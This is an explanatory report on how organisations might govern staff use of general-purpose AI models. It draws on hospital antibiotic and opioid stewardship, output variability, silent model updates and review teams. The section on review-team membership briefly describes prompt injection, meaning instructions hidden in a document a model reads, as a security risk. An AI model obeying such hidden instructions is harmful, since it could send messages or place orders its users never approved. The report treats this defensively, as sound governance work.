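# How organisations govern their own use of powerful AI models

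## The problem, and the drug programmes it borrows from

Organisations that use general-purpose AI models have to decide who may use them, for what work, and how to check whether the use is sound. A general-purpose model, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks, and the user chooses which. A deploying organisation is any organisation that uses such a model in its own work, whether or not it built the model. Examples include hospitals, law firms and tax offices. AI developers are also deploying organisations, because their engineers use their own models, some of them unreleased, to write code and run experiments.

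The organisation is responsible for governing this use for as long as its staff use the model. This work is separate from regulating the firms that sell AI and from making a model safe before its release. Organisations could borrow methods from American hospitals, which run standing programmes to restrain the overuse of antibiotics. Some also run similar programmes for opioid painkillers. These programmes combine a team from several professions, education for prescribers, review of prescriptions and limits on who may order certain drugs. They are examples of stewardship programmes, which are standing programmes inside an organisation that aim to keep the use of a valuable but risky resource appropriate.

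### Uses that nobody approved one by one

Approving most software comes close to approving its use, as with a payroll system that runs the payroll, but a language model can be used for many different tasks. Suppose a hospital buys licences for one so that its doctors can draft letters faster. Within a month, a nurse may be asking it to convert a dose, a manager may be using it to sort complaints, and an analyst may have written a script that sends it every incoming referral with no person reading along. Nobody approved those uses one by one, and nobody could have listed them on the day of purchase. The user may also be an agent, meaning a model that takes actions through software tools over many steps with limited human input. An agent may open files and send messages to do a job that a member of staff described in a single sentence. Some staff will also use tools that the organisation never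 approved, which is known as shadow AI and which this report calls unapproved use.

Organisations can go wrong with AI models in four ways. Overuse is use that adds nothing, or too little to justify the effort and expense. For example, a ward runs every two-line nursing note through a summariser, and someone then has to check summaries as long as the notes. Misuse is use for a purpose that the model is unfit for or that the organisation has ruled out, as when a personnel office ranks job applicants with a tool it licensed for drafting letters. Unsafe use is hazardous use for an acceptable purpose, as when a doctor pastes a patient's full record into a personal chatbot account or signs a model-written discharge summary without reading it. The tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence that it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias, can make an approved use unsafe.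 Needless avoidance is the failure to use a model where it would help. For example, a benefits office keeps retyping scanned forms by hand, and making typing errors, because no one is sure whether the policy lets a model read them.

It helps to distinguish these four problems because fixing one can make another worse. A total ban would end overuse among people who obeyed it, but it would make needless avoidance universal. Avoidance is also the hardest of the four to notice, because work that nobody used a model for doesn't appear in records of model use.

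### Antibiotic stewardship

Antibiotics kill bacteria or stop them growing, and prompt treatment saves lives in conditions such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. But each course also favours bacteria that can survive the drug, and these can spread to other people. An unnecessary antibiotic prescription, unlike one for most other medicines, can therefore harm people other than the patient.

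The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reports in *The Core Elements of Hospital Antibiotic Stewardship Programs* (2019) that about 30% of the antibiotics prescribed in US acute care hospitals are unnecessary or suboptimal. Roughly 20% of hospital patients who receive antibiotics suffer an adverse effect, and patients who didn't need the drug take that risk without any benefit. Antibiotic use can also harm patients who never took the drug, because they can catch resistant bacteria or *Clostridioides difficile*, which antibiotic use encourages and which causes severe and sometimes fatal diarrhoea. CDC estimated that the United States has more than 2.8 million antibiotic-resistant infections a year, and that more than 35,000 people die of them.

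A doctor at the bedside is badly placed to weigh all this, because the possible benefit goes to the patient, while much of the harm occurs later and elsewhere, with no single prescription visibly causing it. A stewardship programme gives somebody in the hospital the job of considering that wider harm.

How far that person should push is partly a matter of values. Kates (2024), in *What Is Antimicrobial Stewardship?*, points out that calling a particular use of antibiotics "overuse" or "misuse" is a judgement that it is wrong. People can disagree about that even if they all accept the good evidence that antibiotic use drives resistance. Some choices are plainly incorrect, such as prescribing a drug that cannot reach the infected tissue. In other cases, a hospital has to decide how to trade off the benefit to today's patients against future resistance. An organisation that tells its staff to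 make "appropriate" use of AI is likewise obliged to say what it is trading off against what.

A physician and a pharmacist usually lead the programme together. In a 2019 survey that CDC cites, 59% of US hospitals had this arrangement. Other staff support them. Microbiology staff know which local bacteria resist which drugs, and infection control staff follow outbreaks. Nurses can tell whether a patient has symptoms that would justify a urine culture. Information technology staff build the hospital's guidelines into the screens on which doctors place orders. The pharmacy and therapeutics committee, which helps to set the hospital's drug policy, can turn the team's advice into rules. According to CDC, prescribing is ultimately under the direction of the medical staff, so a programme led by a pharmacist still needs a designated physician to support it.

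CDC's framework has seven core elements:

- Hospital leadership commitment: executives provide staff, money and information technology, and give the programme's leaders time to run it.
- Accountability: a named leader, or a pair of co-leaders, answers for management and outcomes.
- Pharmacy expertise: a pharmacist, ideally a co-leader, leads the practical work of improving antibiotic use.
- Action: the programme intervenes in prescribing, for example through prior approval or audit and feedback.
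- Tracking: staff monitor prescribing, the effect of their own interventions, and outcomes such as *C. difficile* infection and resistance.
- Reporting: prescribers, pharmacists, nurses and hospital leaders regularly receive the figures.
- Education: prescribers, pharmacists, nurses and patients learn about adverse reactions, resistance and good prescribing.

Most of this list concerns money, named people and counting. That is probably deliberate, since stewardship programmes commonly report a lack of resources as their main obstacle. Action is the element that most directly affects an individual prescription, and two tools dominate it.

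The first is prior approval, which hospitals call preauthorisation. A doctor who wants a drug on the restricted list must get a named reviewer's agreement before using it. The second is audit and feedback, in which the doctor prescribes freely and an expert physician or pharmacist then reviews the case and tells the doctor what, if anything, should change. Prior approval can stop a bad prescription before the first dose, but a very sick patient may not be able to wait for it. Audit leaves the decision with the doctor and causes no delay, but it takes up experts' time and happens after the drug has been prescribed. In its later list of priorities for hospitals, CDC describes these as the two most effective stewardship interventions and expects a programme to run at least one of them, alongside treatment recommendations written for that hospital. Doctors also learn from both, because they discuss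 a real case with the reviewer, sometimes face to face on the ward.

Each tool has a direct counterpart for AI. With prior approval, a named reviewer must agree before staff use a restricted model or use a model for a restricted purpose. With audit and feedback, reviewers check a sample of actual use and report their findings to the users. This depends on a use log, which stores prompts, outputs, model version, tools called and user identity. Hospitals already keep prescription records for clinical and legal reasons, but a use log exists only if the organisation decides to keep one.

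Opioid stewardship applies much the same methods to painkillers such as morphine and oxycodone, but its aim is to prevent dependence and overdose, in the patient or in someone at home who takes the leftover tablets. It does not have to preserve the drug's effectiveness, as antibiotic stewardship does, because giving morphine to one patient does not make it work less well for the next. Undertreatment is also much easier to notice than it is with antibiotics, because a patient without enough pain relief will usually say so. An opioid programme therefore tries to match the drug and the quantity to the pain, and has to count untreated pain as its own failure. Opioid stewardship may be the closer parallel for an organisation with a language model, because the model does not become less effective with use, and the worry is harm to the people who rely on it and to those they serve.

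### Whether the programmes work

Cochrane, an international network that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, examined the hospital programmes in *Improving how physicians working in hospital settings prescribe antibiotics* (Peter Davey and colleagues, 2017). The review covers 221 studies published up to January 2015, including 58 randomised trials. It sorts the interventions into two kinds: restriction, which uses rules to reduce the opportunity to prescribe badly, and enablement, which uses advice, reminders or feedback to make it easier to prescribe well. The review mainly compared having an intervention with having none.

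| Outcome | Result with an intervention | Randomised trials | Participants | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients whose treatment followed hospital policy | 58%, against 43% without | 29 | 23,394 | High |
| Length of antibiotic treatment | 1.95 days shorter, from 11.0 days | 14 | 3,318 | High |
| Deaths | 11% in both groups | 28 | 15,827 | Moderate |
| Length of hospital stay | 1.12 days shorter | 15 | 3,834 | Moderate |

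The row on deaths is important because making a drug hard to get reduces its use but may also leave some patients without a drug they need. The trials showed little sign of that harm, with a confidence interval for the difference in deaths running from one percentage point fewer to no difference. The trials were of mixed quality, and 62% were at high risk of bias. However, the main results hardly changed when the reviewers kept only the trials at low risk, and they judged that further trials comparing stewardship with no intervention were unlikely to change the conclusions.

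The table's figures for following policy measure doctors' behaviour rather than patients' health, and a rate of 58% still leaves about two patients in five treated outside the policy. CIDRAP's *Review finds antibiotic stewardship works but not optimally*, a report by the news service of an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, notes that the reviewers themselves considered this rate too low. Reducing resistance is much of the programmes' purpose, but the evidence on it is poor. Across 11 studies, resistant gram-negative bacteria (gram-negative is one of the two broad classes of bacteria) fell by a median of 12.9%, but the middle half of the results ranged from a 35.3% fall to a 25.2% rise. *C. difficile* infections fell by a median of 48.6% in seven studies. Cochrane rates the certainty of both findings as very low. The programmes clearly change doctors' behaviour, apparently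 safely, but their effect on resistance remains largely unproven.

In the review, restriction (rules) and enablement (help) were each associated with better compliance, and restriction worked better where the hospital added enablement to it. Enabling interventions that included feedback probably did better than those without, but only 4 of the 23 randomised trials of enabling interventions in that analysis used feedback. The 29 trials behind the rise from 43% to 58% mostly tested enablement, so that figure cannot be used to defend a purely restrictive AI policy. Restriction may also delay treatment and damage trust between infection specialists and ward teams, but the evidence for this, from one trial and six non-randomised studies, is of low certainty.

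A later review, *Association Between Antimicrobial Stewardship Programs and Antibiotic Use Globally* (Zay Ya, Win and colleagues, 2023), covers a wider range of settings. It includes 52 studies with more than 1.7 million patients, from primary care clinics and nursing homes as well as hospitals, and pools the 34 studies with enough data. The share of patients who received an antibiotic prescription fell by 10 percentage points after a programme began. Antibiotic consumption, measured as the quantity of drug per 100 days of patient care, fell by 28% (95% confidence interval 8% to 44%).

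These figures are less reliable than Cochrane's. Only 12 of the 52 studies were randomised trials, and many of the rest compared a hospital with its own past, so some of the fall could reflect seasons, changes in infection control or a trend already under way. Zay Ya and colleagues caution against treating the pooled figures as causal effects. A statistical test also suggested publication bias, meaning that studies with disappointing results may not have been published. The average also combines very different results. Prescriptions fell by 6% in high-income countries and by 30% in low- and middle-income ones, where the estimate rests on four studies, three of them Chinese. Programmes that combined several components, which are closest to what people usually mean by a stewardship programme, showed a 5% fall in prescriptions that was not statistically significant. The review is useful mainly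 as a sign that the direction of the effect holds outside the large hospitals of rich countries. Cochrane's trials are better evidence of how large the effect is and whether stewardship causes it.

### How the programmes spread

In 2014, when CDC called on every US hospital to set up an antibiotic stewardship programme, 41% had all seven core elements in place. The figure was 85% by 2018 and almost 89% in 2019 (Barlam, 2021, *The state of antibiotic stewardship programs in 2021*). It was 95% in 2021 (Rodzik, Buckel and colleagues, *Leveraging Health Systems to Expand and Enhance Antibiotic Stewardship in Outpatient Settings*) and 96% in 2023 (CDC, 2024). Large and teaching hospitals were consistently ahead of small ones.

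Accreditation rules and federal regulation both supported this. The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits hospitals, made a stewardship programme a condition of accreditation from January 2017 in its *New Antimicrobial Stewardship Standard*, and added to the requirements from January 2023. The federal government followed in 2019. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of participation* (2020) requires hospitals that take part in Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, to have an active, hospital-wide stewardship programme to optimise antibiotic use.

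Rodzik and colleagues credit both sets of requirements with helping to spur the hospital programmes. The dates suggest that the federal rule mattered less than one might suppose, or mattered later, since more than four-fifths of the rise between 2014 and 2021 had happened by 2018. CDC's call, a national action plan in 2015 and the accreditation standard all came before the rule. Clinics outside hospitals, which the requirements mostly do not cover, provide better evidence that the requirements had an effect. In 2020 The Pew Charitable Trusts and the hospital group Intermountain Health held discussions with 20 health systems and collaborative networks. In 17 of them, at least three-quarters of the hospitals took part in the system's stewardship work. In only three did at least three-quarters of the outpatient clinics take part, even though outpatient care accounts for most of the antibiotics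 that Americans take. The requirements may not explain the whole gap, because hospital programmes also save their owners more money.

The high figures also rest on hospitals' own answers to an annual survey. For a stricter measure, CDC chose priorities within six of the seven elements, based on the approaches it considers most effective. CDC's *Antibiotic Use and Stewardship in the United States* (2026) reports that 20% of hospitals met the priorities for all six in 2025, up from 16% the year before.

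Antibiotic stewardship programmes have become more common in hospitals, but prescribing has changed less. CIDRAP's *1 in 2 US hospital patients received an antibiotic in 2023* describes a federal and state survey of hospitals in ten states. In 2023, 215 of 218 hospitals had stewardship programmes, compared with 158 of 199 in a similar survey in 2015. In the 151 hospitals that took part both times, 49.2% of patients were on an antibiotic in 2015 and 49.1% in 2023.

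The researchers warn against reading this as proof that stewardship failed, because hospital patients have become more complex to treat and a lower total is not the same as better use. Four-fifths of the hospitals also had a programme already in 2015, so the comparison is mostly between hospitals with stewardship and the same hospitals eight years later. The mix of drugs did change. Use of fluoroquinolones, a class that carries federal safety warnings and that stewardship teams have tried to curb, dropped from 9.2% of patients to 2.8%, while use of the newer cephalosporins rose from 12.3% to 18.6%. Some of that may be substitution, which a team that counted only fluoroquinolones would have missed.

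### From antibiotics to algorithms

Eaneff, Obermeyer and Butte brought the idea to AI in October 2020 with *The Case for Algorithmic Stewardship for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies*, a short opinion article in the medical journal *JAMA*. They proposed that health systems create "algorithmic stewardship" programmes, similar in role to antibiotic stewardship committees. The programmes would oversee the AI and machine learning tools in use and ensure that they were safe, effective and fair, and benefited diverse patient populations.

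Two features of the proposal stand out beside the drug programmes. It gives the health system that uses an algorithm a continuing duty to oversee it, whatever the manufacturer or a regulator may have checked beforehand. It also makes fairness an explicit aim, which is not among CDC's three stated purposes for antibiotic stewardship (treating infections effectively, protecting patients from harm and combating resistance). Fairness matters here because an algorithm can perform well on average but badly for a group of patients whom its training data represented poorly. The proposal does not list restraint, the original aim of antibiotic stewardship, among its own aims.

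Four months later, the journal printed a letter in response, *Algorithmic Stewardship in Health Care* (Li and Wang, 2021). The letter's library record also lists the affiliations and financial disclosures of Eaneff, Obermeyer and Butte, which suggests that the journal printed their reply alongside it.

The proposal was made two years before the release of ChatGPT and was designed for predictive algorithms. A typical one takes a patient's vital signs and laboratory results and returns a score for the risk of sepsis. It has one kind of input, one kind of output and one purpose, so a committee can enter it in an inventory, compare its scores with what later happened to the patients, and check whether it does worse for some groups than for others. With a general-purpose model, staff can draft letters, convert doses and sort referrals under the same licence, so an inventory entry that gives only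 the product's name leaves out most of what the committee needs to know. A review team (the multidisciplinary group that approves, sets conditions on and withdraws uses of AI) has to judge a model together with a use. Its approved list, the counterpart of a hospital's formulary of permitted drugs, therefore has to record both, along with the conditions that apply to each pairing.

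## How a model's output differs from a prescription

Before a review team adds a model and a use to its approved list, it has to know what it is approving. For a drug, a prescription specifies this in one line: the drug, dose, route (such as by mouth or into a vein), duration and indication (the condition being treated). Two pharmacists who read that line will supply the same medicine. A language model's output depends on more things, and the user controls only some of them. They include the model version, the system instructions (standing text that the software sends with every request), the user's prompt, the documents the software retrieves, the connected tools and chance. A person then edits the result.

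Suppose a woman is going home after a week in hospital with pneumonia. The ward stopped her blood thinner because of a bleed, and a specialist's note recommends restarting it in a week if her blood count is stable. On Thursday a doctor has a language model draft the discharge summary, the letter that tells her family doctor what happened. She stays another night, and on Friday a colleague who can't find the draft has the model write a new one from the same record. The two drafts read equally well, but only Thursday's includes the advice about restarting the blood thinner.

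| Part of a prescription | Nearest counterpart for a model's output | In the two drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Drug: a named substance, the same in every box | Model version, which the supplier can alter without changing the name | The same model name appears on both days, and nobody on the ward can tell whether anything behind it changed |
| Dose: so many milligrams | None that measures effect | One request each |
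| Route: how the drug enters the body | System instructions, retrieved documents and connected tools | The software's search step finds the specialist's note on Thursday and misses it on Friday |
| Duration: a course that ends | None, because the text stays in the record | Another hospital may copy from the signed summary years later |
| Indication: the condition under treatment | The user's prompt, which gives a task and often no reason for it | "Summarise this stay" on Thursday, "Summarise this stay briefly" on Friday |
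| No counterpart | Sampling: chance in the choice of words | The drafts could differ even if every other row matched |
| Dispensing: the pharmacist supplies what the doctor ordered | Editing: a person changes the text before using it | Thursday's doctor corrects two dates, and Friday's signs the draft unread |

The patient is fictional, but the error is common. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation by Kahl and colleagues in which clinicians reviewed 147 AI-written chart summaries and flagged 46 omissions and 5 invented statements. Omissions are also harder to catch, because a careful reader can check an invented statement against the record, but nothing in Friday's draft shows that a sentence is missing.

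With a model, the product itself varies, whereas a drug stays the same and its effects vary because patients differ. The same dose cures one patient and gives another a rash, and the trials behind the drug's licence measured that variation.

### Identical requests, different answers

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick one token at random, which is called sampling. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the more likely tokens. The probability of a token with score *z* is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of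 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to about 69% and 31%. At a temperature of zero the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the same request should give the same answer every time.

In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same request, even at temperature zero, a setting that should in theory make its output repeatable. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), published by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 versions of the answer. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

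The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the steps. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server batches many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. One user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that token.

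Engineers can remove this variation. When Thinking Machines rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the output, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with an improved version of the fix, against 26 without it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a similar option in SGLang, an open-source program for running models. Sets of 50 trials gave up to 18 different outputs in the normal mode and one in the deterministic mode.

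Most organisations can't apply the fix, because they buy access to a model that somebody else runs. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) tested 14 commercial deployments of this kind, each being one model reached through one supplier's service. The models had to judge whether public documents about a blood glucose meter met a stated requirement, answer "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine", and quote the evidence. Suzuki sent each deployment 70 prompts, five times on each of two days. Every deployment's output varied on at least one prompt, and 12 of the 14 changed a verdict. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 returned "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times on the same day. Within a day, its verdict changed on 11 of the 70 prompts and the passages it cited changed on 23, so the evidence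 could differ even when the verdict did not. Eight deployments did not accept a temperature of zero.

Suzuki's company built a rival system that runs on its own server and repeats its answers exactly, so the company has an interest in the result. The study also measured only whether answers repeated, not whether they were right. But the requests were identical, and the finding fits the mechanism that Thinking Machines had already explained.

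Variation is more serious when the model is an agent that can act. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models 50 tasks in a simulated hospital record system and ran each task five times with identical inputs. At a temperature of 0.7, the larger model placed orders in 43 of the tasks, and the orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 tasks it placed an order on some runs and none on others. In 28 the runs disagreed about a coded value, a dose or the substance to test for. The smaller model varied less, and its runs never disagreed about those details. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that none of these rates generalises, and the models were far weaker than those a hospital would probably buy. More usefully, they found that in 22 of the 43 tasks the test gave all five runs the same failing mark although the agent had done materially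 different things.

Models give more consistent results on closed questions. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), three runs gave the same answer on 92.3% to 100% of questions, depending on the model. Average scores can also be stable. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) scored models three times on how well they backed clinical claims with quotations. GPT-5 mini scored 78.3, 81.8 and 79.5, and the main conclusions did not change. An organisation can therefore compare two products by their average over many cases, even though neither will reliably produce the same summary twice for the same patient.

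A review team therefore learns little from a single successful demonstration and would do better to run the same few cases many times. The organisation also has to store the outputs, because nobody can count on recreating Friday's draft from Friday's prompt the way a pharmacist can work out from an old prescription what the patient received. A perfectly repeatable model could still be wrong. It might have left out the blood thinner on both days, and the difference between the two drafts is one of the few clues that something was missing.

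### Changes after approval

A company that hosts a language model can often change it without a regulator's consent and go on selling it under the same name, whereas a drug company needs that consent to change the active ingredient of a tablet. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists some possible changes. The model's supplier may train it further, replace it with a smaller model trained to imitate it, store its numbers at lower precision to save money (quantisation), or rewrite the system instructions.

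Users would rarely notice most of these changes by reading answers, because answers vary anyway. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used a more sensitive method, requesting a single token from 189 commercial model services every hour for more than four months and recording the probabilities attached to it. A lasting shift in those probabilities suggests that the model has changed. The study found 37 suspected changes, affecting 29 services, or about 15% of those monitored. Of the suppliers asked for confirmation, two replied that they couldn't share details, and one of these, Nebius AI, added that it makes changes regularly.

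Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The published files of such a model stay fixed, but most customers use it through a hosting company, which decides how to run it. An open-weight model therefore protects an organisation from silent changes only if the organisation runs the model itself. Even then, outputs can change with the hardware. When Suzuki moved a self-hosted system to a different type of chip, with the same model and settings, 34 of 776 verdicts changed.

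An update can improve a model on average and still make it fail at the one task a department relies on. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes earlier research on these "negative flips" and argues that software for detecting drift is not enough by itself. Somebody has to decide whether to re-approve the model, set new conditions or withdraw it. If the model is hosted, the organisation may never learn that this decision is needed. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, note that hospitals may not know when a vendor has updated a model, and suggest that finding a weakness in one model should prompt checks on related ones.

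A test on one day can also miss a change that appears the next. In Suzuki's experiment, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict on all five runs of every prompt within each day. But between the two days, one or two verdicts changed on each service for reasons Suzuki could not determine, although the model's name stayed the same.

### Tools and surrounding software

The same model can behave differently depending on which product staff use to reach it. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, put 50 patients' health questions to two versions of GPT, through both ChatGPT and the programming interface that researchers and software developers use. They asked each question three times in a fresh session. With GPT-5.3, ChatGPT's answers averaged 377 words, against 268 through the programming interface, and more often asked the user for more information. With GPT-5.4, answers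 through the programming interface did so more often. The clinical content differed much less. A hospital that tests a model through one product but gives its doctors another has therefore tested only an approximation of what they use.

Surrounding software can also add abilities. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "non-model gains" for improvements that don't come from a better underlying model. One source is extra computation while the model works on an answer, and one such technique let a small open model match much larger reasoning models. Another source is the system around the model, such as tools, elaborate prompts or several agents working together. Google's Big Sleep, for example, gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown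 software vulnerability. A third source is access to restricted assets, such as classified data or specialised equipment.

Goemans and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, write mainly about developers that test a model before release but can't foresee what customers will build with it. Customers have the same problem on a smaller scale. A hospital's review team may reasonably approve a model for drafting discharge summaries because a doctor reads every draft. If the IT department later connects it to the ordering system, the model can order blood tests and change prescriptions. Its entry on the approved list would still be accurate, but the hospital would be running a system that nobody had reviewed. The nearest equivalent in medicine is a drug interaction, where two drugs that are safe separately cause harm together.

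Connections can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the model's ability. In the simulation that Bellibatlu and colleagues used, some orders went to an address that a real record server would reject, but the software still returned a success message to the agent. On a real ward, the agent might then report a test as ordered when no laboratory had received the request.

Goemans and colleagues respond to the objection that the underlying model still limits what any tool can achieve, and that the most impressive systems use the best models anyway. They agree that reviewing the model remains worthwhile, but argue for adding other checks. They also concede that most systems built on these models don't significantly extend what the models can do, so a review team doesn't have to reopen a case whenever someone improves a prompt. Giving a system new permission to act, or access to a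 new store of confidential data, is a much better reason for a fresh review.

### Open-ended use and the missing dose

Doctors sometimes prescribe a drug for a condition outside its licence, but the drug's chemistry limits its possible uses in a way that nothing limits a language model's. Kellogg and colleagues point out that a model uses the same ability, summarising, to write discharge summaries, notes from recorded consultations and instructions for patients. They propose monitoring such shared abilities across tasks, because no hospital could separately monitor every task its staff invent. They also expect some staff to refine prompts for private use and never report them.

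Small differences in how people use an approved tool can also matter. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) cites work by Hager and colleagues in which the performance of clinical language models varied by 8 to 50% with the phrasing of a request and by 5 to 18% with the order of the information. Two doctors who follow the same policy may therefore get results of different quality. For example, if one of them adds the word "briefly" to a prompt, the model might leave out a sentence about a blood thinner.

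Antibiotic programmes can add up consumption across a hospital because drugs come in doses, but language models have no equivalent unit. Suppliers charge by the token, and Lin and colleagues report that health systems now track token spending as a budget line and drop tools that cost more than they are worth. Tokens resemble doses in one respect, since extra computation can make the same model more capable, but they are a poor measure of exposure to harm. A model may use thousands of tokens to tidy the minutes of a meeting and only a few to tell a nurse whether a patient has a penicillin allergy, where a wrong answer could seriously harm the patient.

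This removes one of the drug programmes' simplest goals, which is to use less. Asking a model to check its work uses more tokens but may make the result safer, and staff might stop doing it if their organisation aimed to use fewer tokens. Counting requests or active users has a similar fault, because it gives a harmless request the same weight as a dangerous one.

### Whether using a model wears anything out

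Antibiotic stewardship can justify restraining a competent doctor who is acting in good faith, because using antibiotics makes them less effective for everyone, and a rule protects that shared resource better than individual conscience does. A model doesn't become less effective with use, so an organisation that borrows such rules for AI needs some comparable reason to interfere.

Loss of staff skill is probably the closest parallel to resistance. If doctors stop writing summaries themselves, each saves time at once but loses a little practice, and the whole ward is worse off when the system fails. Kellogg and colleagues warn that this loss of skill can make it hard to take a model offline just when its performance has deteriorated. Like resistance, the loss builds up gradually and partly harms other people, but it mostly stays inside the organisation, and practice may reverse it. Kellogg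 and colleagues recommend that professionals regularly perform high-impact tasks without AI.

Medical records are another shared resource. An error in a signed summary can pass into the next referral and then into another model's prompt, until nobody knows where it came from. Lin and colleagues' work suggests that records could also become less useful as evidence of human judgement. Their tool detects omissions by learning from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use, because those summaries show what clinicians thought worth including. If models draft most summaries from now on, later records will show less of what clinicians thought. Lin and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it suggests that using models could gradually exhaust the supply of such evidence.

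Goemans and colleagues also warn that many organisations may come to depend on one or two models, so that a subtle flaw would appear in many organisations at once. No single buyer causes this or can prevent it, so it is a collective problem, as resistance is.

Leaked data and dangerous capabilities also harm outsiders, but the shared-resource argument adds little to the case for controlling them. Someone who pastes a patient's record into a personal chatbot account breaches that patient's confidence, and this would be just as wrong if nobody else did it. Duties of confidentiality already cover it. Similarly, a single use of a model that can help a criminal break into computer systems may do serious harm. That is a good reason to restrict access, but it is closer to the reason for restricting explosives than to the reason for restricting antibiotics.

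Much ordinary use does no comparable harm. An office worker who asks a model to shorten a non-confidential email uses a little money and electricity but leaves the next worker no worse off. The employer may still object to the waste, as it might to needless printing, but it can't claim to be protecting a common resource. The moral argument behind antibiotic stewardship therefore supports limits on particular uses, especially those that add to shared records or replace skills the organisation will need again, but it doesn't support a general presumption that less AI use is better.

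An organisation also has limited control over any shared resource. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* observes that most medical use of language models happens when patients consult consumer chatbots directly, where no hospital's programme can govern it.

### Drug, device or supervised worker

The same article nevertheless proposes "clinical stewardship" of language models, under which health systems would validate tools locally, monitor them and limit them to suitable roles. Like Eaneff and colleagues' earlier proposal for predictive algorithms, this places a continuing duty on the organisation that uses the tool. The drug comparison also raises the question of whether a competent professional should use a permitted product in a particular case, which buying or testing the product doesn't answer. The organisation must still decide what counts as good use.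 *From the Editor* (2024), in a medical ethics journal's issue on antimicrobial stewardship, adds that good use has to be balanced against the autonomy of patients and professionals.

Others would start from the rules for software and medical devices. Manufacturers must already validate the software in their quality systems for its intended use, and revalidate it when it changes. Suzuki argues that an AI system for this kind of regulated work should give the same assessment whenever the documents, questions and configuration are the same, because an auditor could then list exactly what a change had altered. This approach directly addresses silent updates and varying answers, which the drug comparison barely covers. Some regulators have taken a similar view. A consultation draft of European rules for drug manufacturing covered only models with fixed outputs and excluded large language models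 from critical uses, although its drafters have since discussed admitting them. The approach suits a narrow tool for checking documents, but a general-purpose assistant has no single intended use to validate.

A model with varied tasks, uneven work and access to office systems can also resemble a junior employee. On this view, the organisation should decide what the model may do alone, restrict its access and make a named person responsible for the result. Goemans and colleagues describe similar measures under the heading of agent governance, including limits on access and a unique identity for each agent. This is the most natural approach for an agent that can place orders. But a manager learns over months which junior doctor forgets to mention blood thinners, and that kind of knowledge may not carry over when a supplier replaces a model overnight. Supervision also depends on the supervisor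 noticing errors, which automation bias makes less likely.

For the discharge summary, the device rules are the most useful for finding out what changed between Thursday and Friday, and under the employment model, the doctor who signed Friday's draft is clearly responsible for it. Of the three approaches, only a stewardship programme gives someone the job of asking whether a doctor who has looked after the patient all week should be using a model to write the summary.

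## The review team and the approved list

No single profession can judge whether a hospital ward should use a language model to draft its discharge summaries. The ward's doctors know what a family doctor needs from a summary, but few of them know where the software sends patient records. The IT staff know where the records go, but may not have seen tired junior doctors signing many summaries at the end of a shift. A review team brings these people together and records its decisions in an approved list.

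### Who sits on the team

The people who will use a tool know how it is likely to be used in practice. Someone requesting a tool may promise that a doctor will read every draft, but the doctors know that discharges pile up at four in the afternoon, when they may not have time. Technical staff can find out which documents the software retrieves, what happens when its search step fails, and whether the organisation can keep the model at one version. Security staff consider how an attacker could misuse the tool, such as by hiding instructions in a document that the model will read (prompt injection). This is more dangerous if the model can also send messages or place orders.

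Privacy staff ask who keeps the prompts and for how long. Lawyers read the contract to see whether the supplier must give notice of changes, and who pays if an error injures someone. Quality and safety staff know what has gone wrong before. If incident reports show that summaries written by staff leave out advice about blood thinners, the team should test whether the model's summaries do too.

The people a tool affects are the easiest to leave out of its review, because they don't work at the organisation. Stanford Health Care, a Californian hospital group, consults them through HEAL-AI, a university lab that assesses the ethics of proposed AI tools. According to HEAL-AI's *Our Process*, the lab interviews eight to ten people about each tool, including the people proposing it, its intended users and patients. It also trains a standing panel of patients and asks them, for example, how a predictive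 tool should balance false alarms against missed cases. Without such a panel, whoever sets the tool's threshold decides this, perhaps without realising that it is a value judgement.

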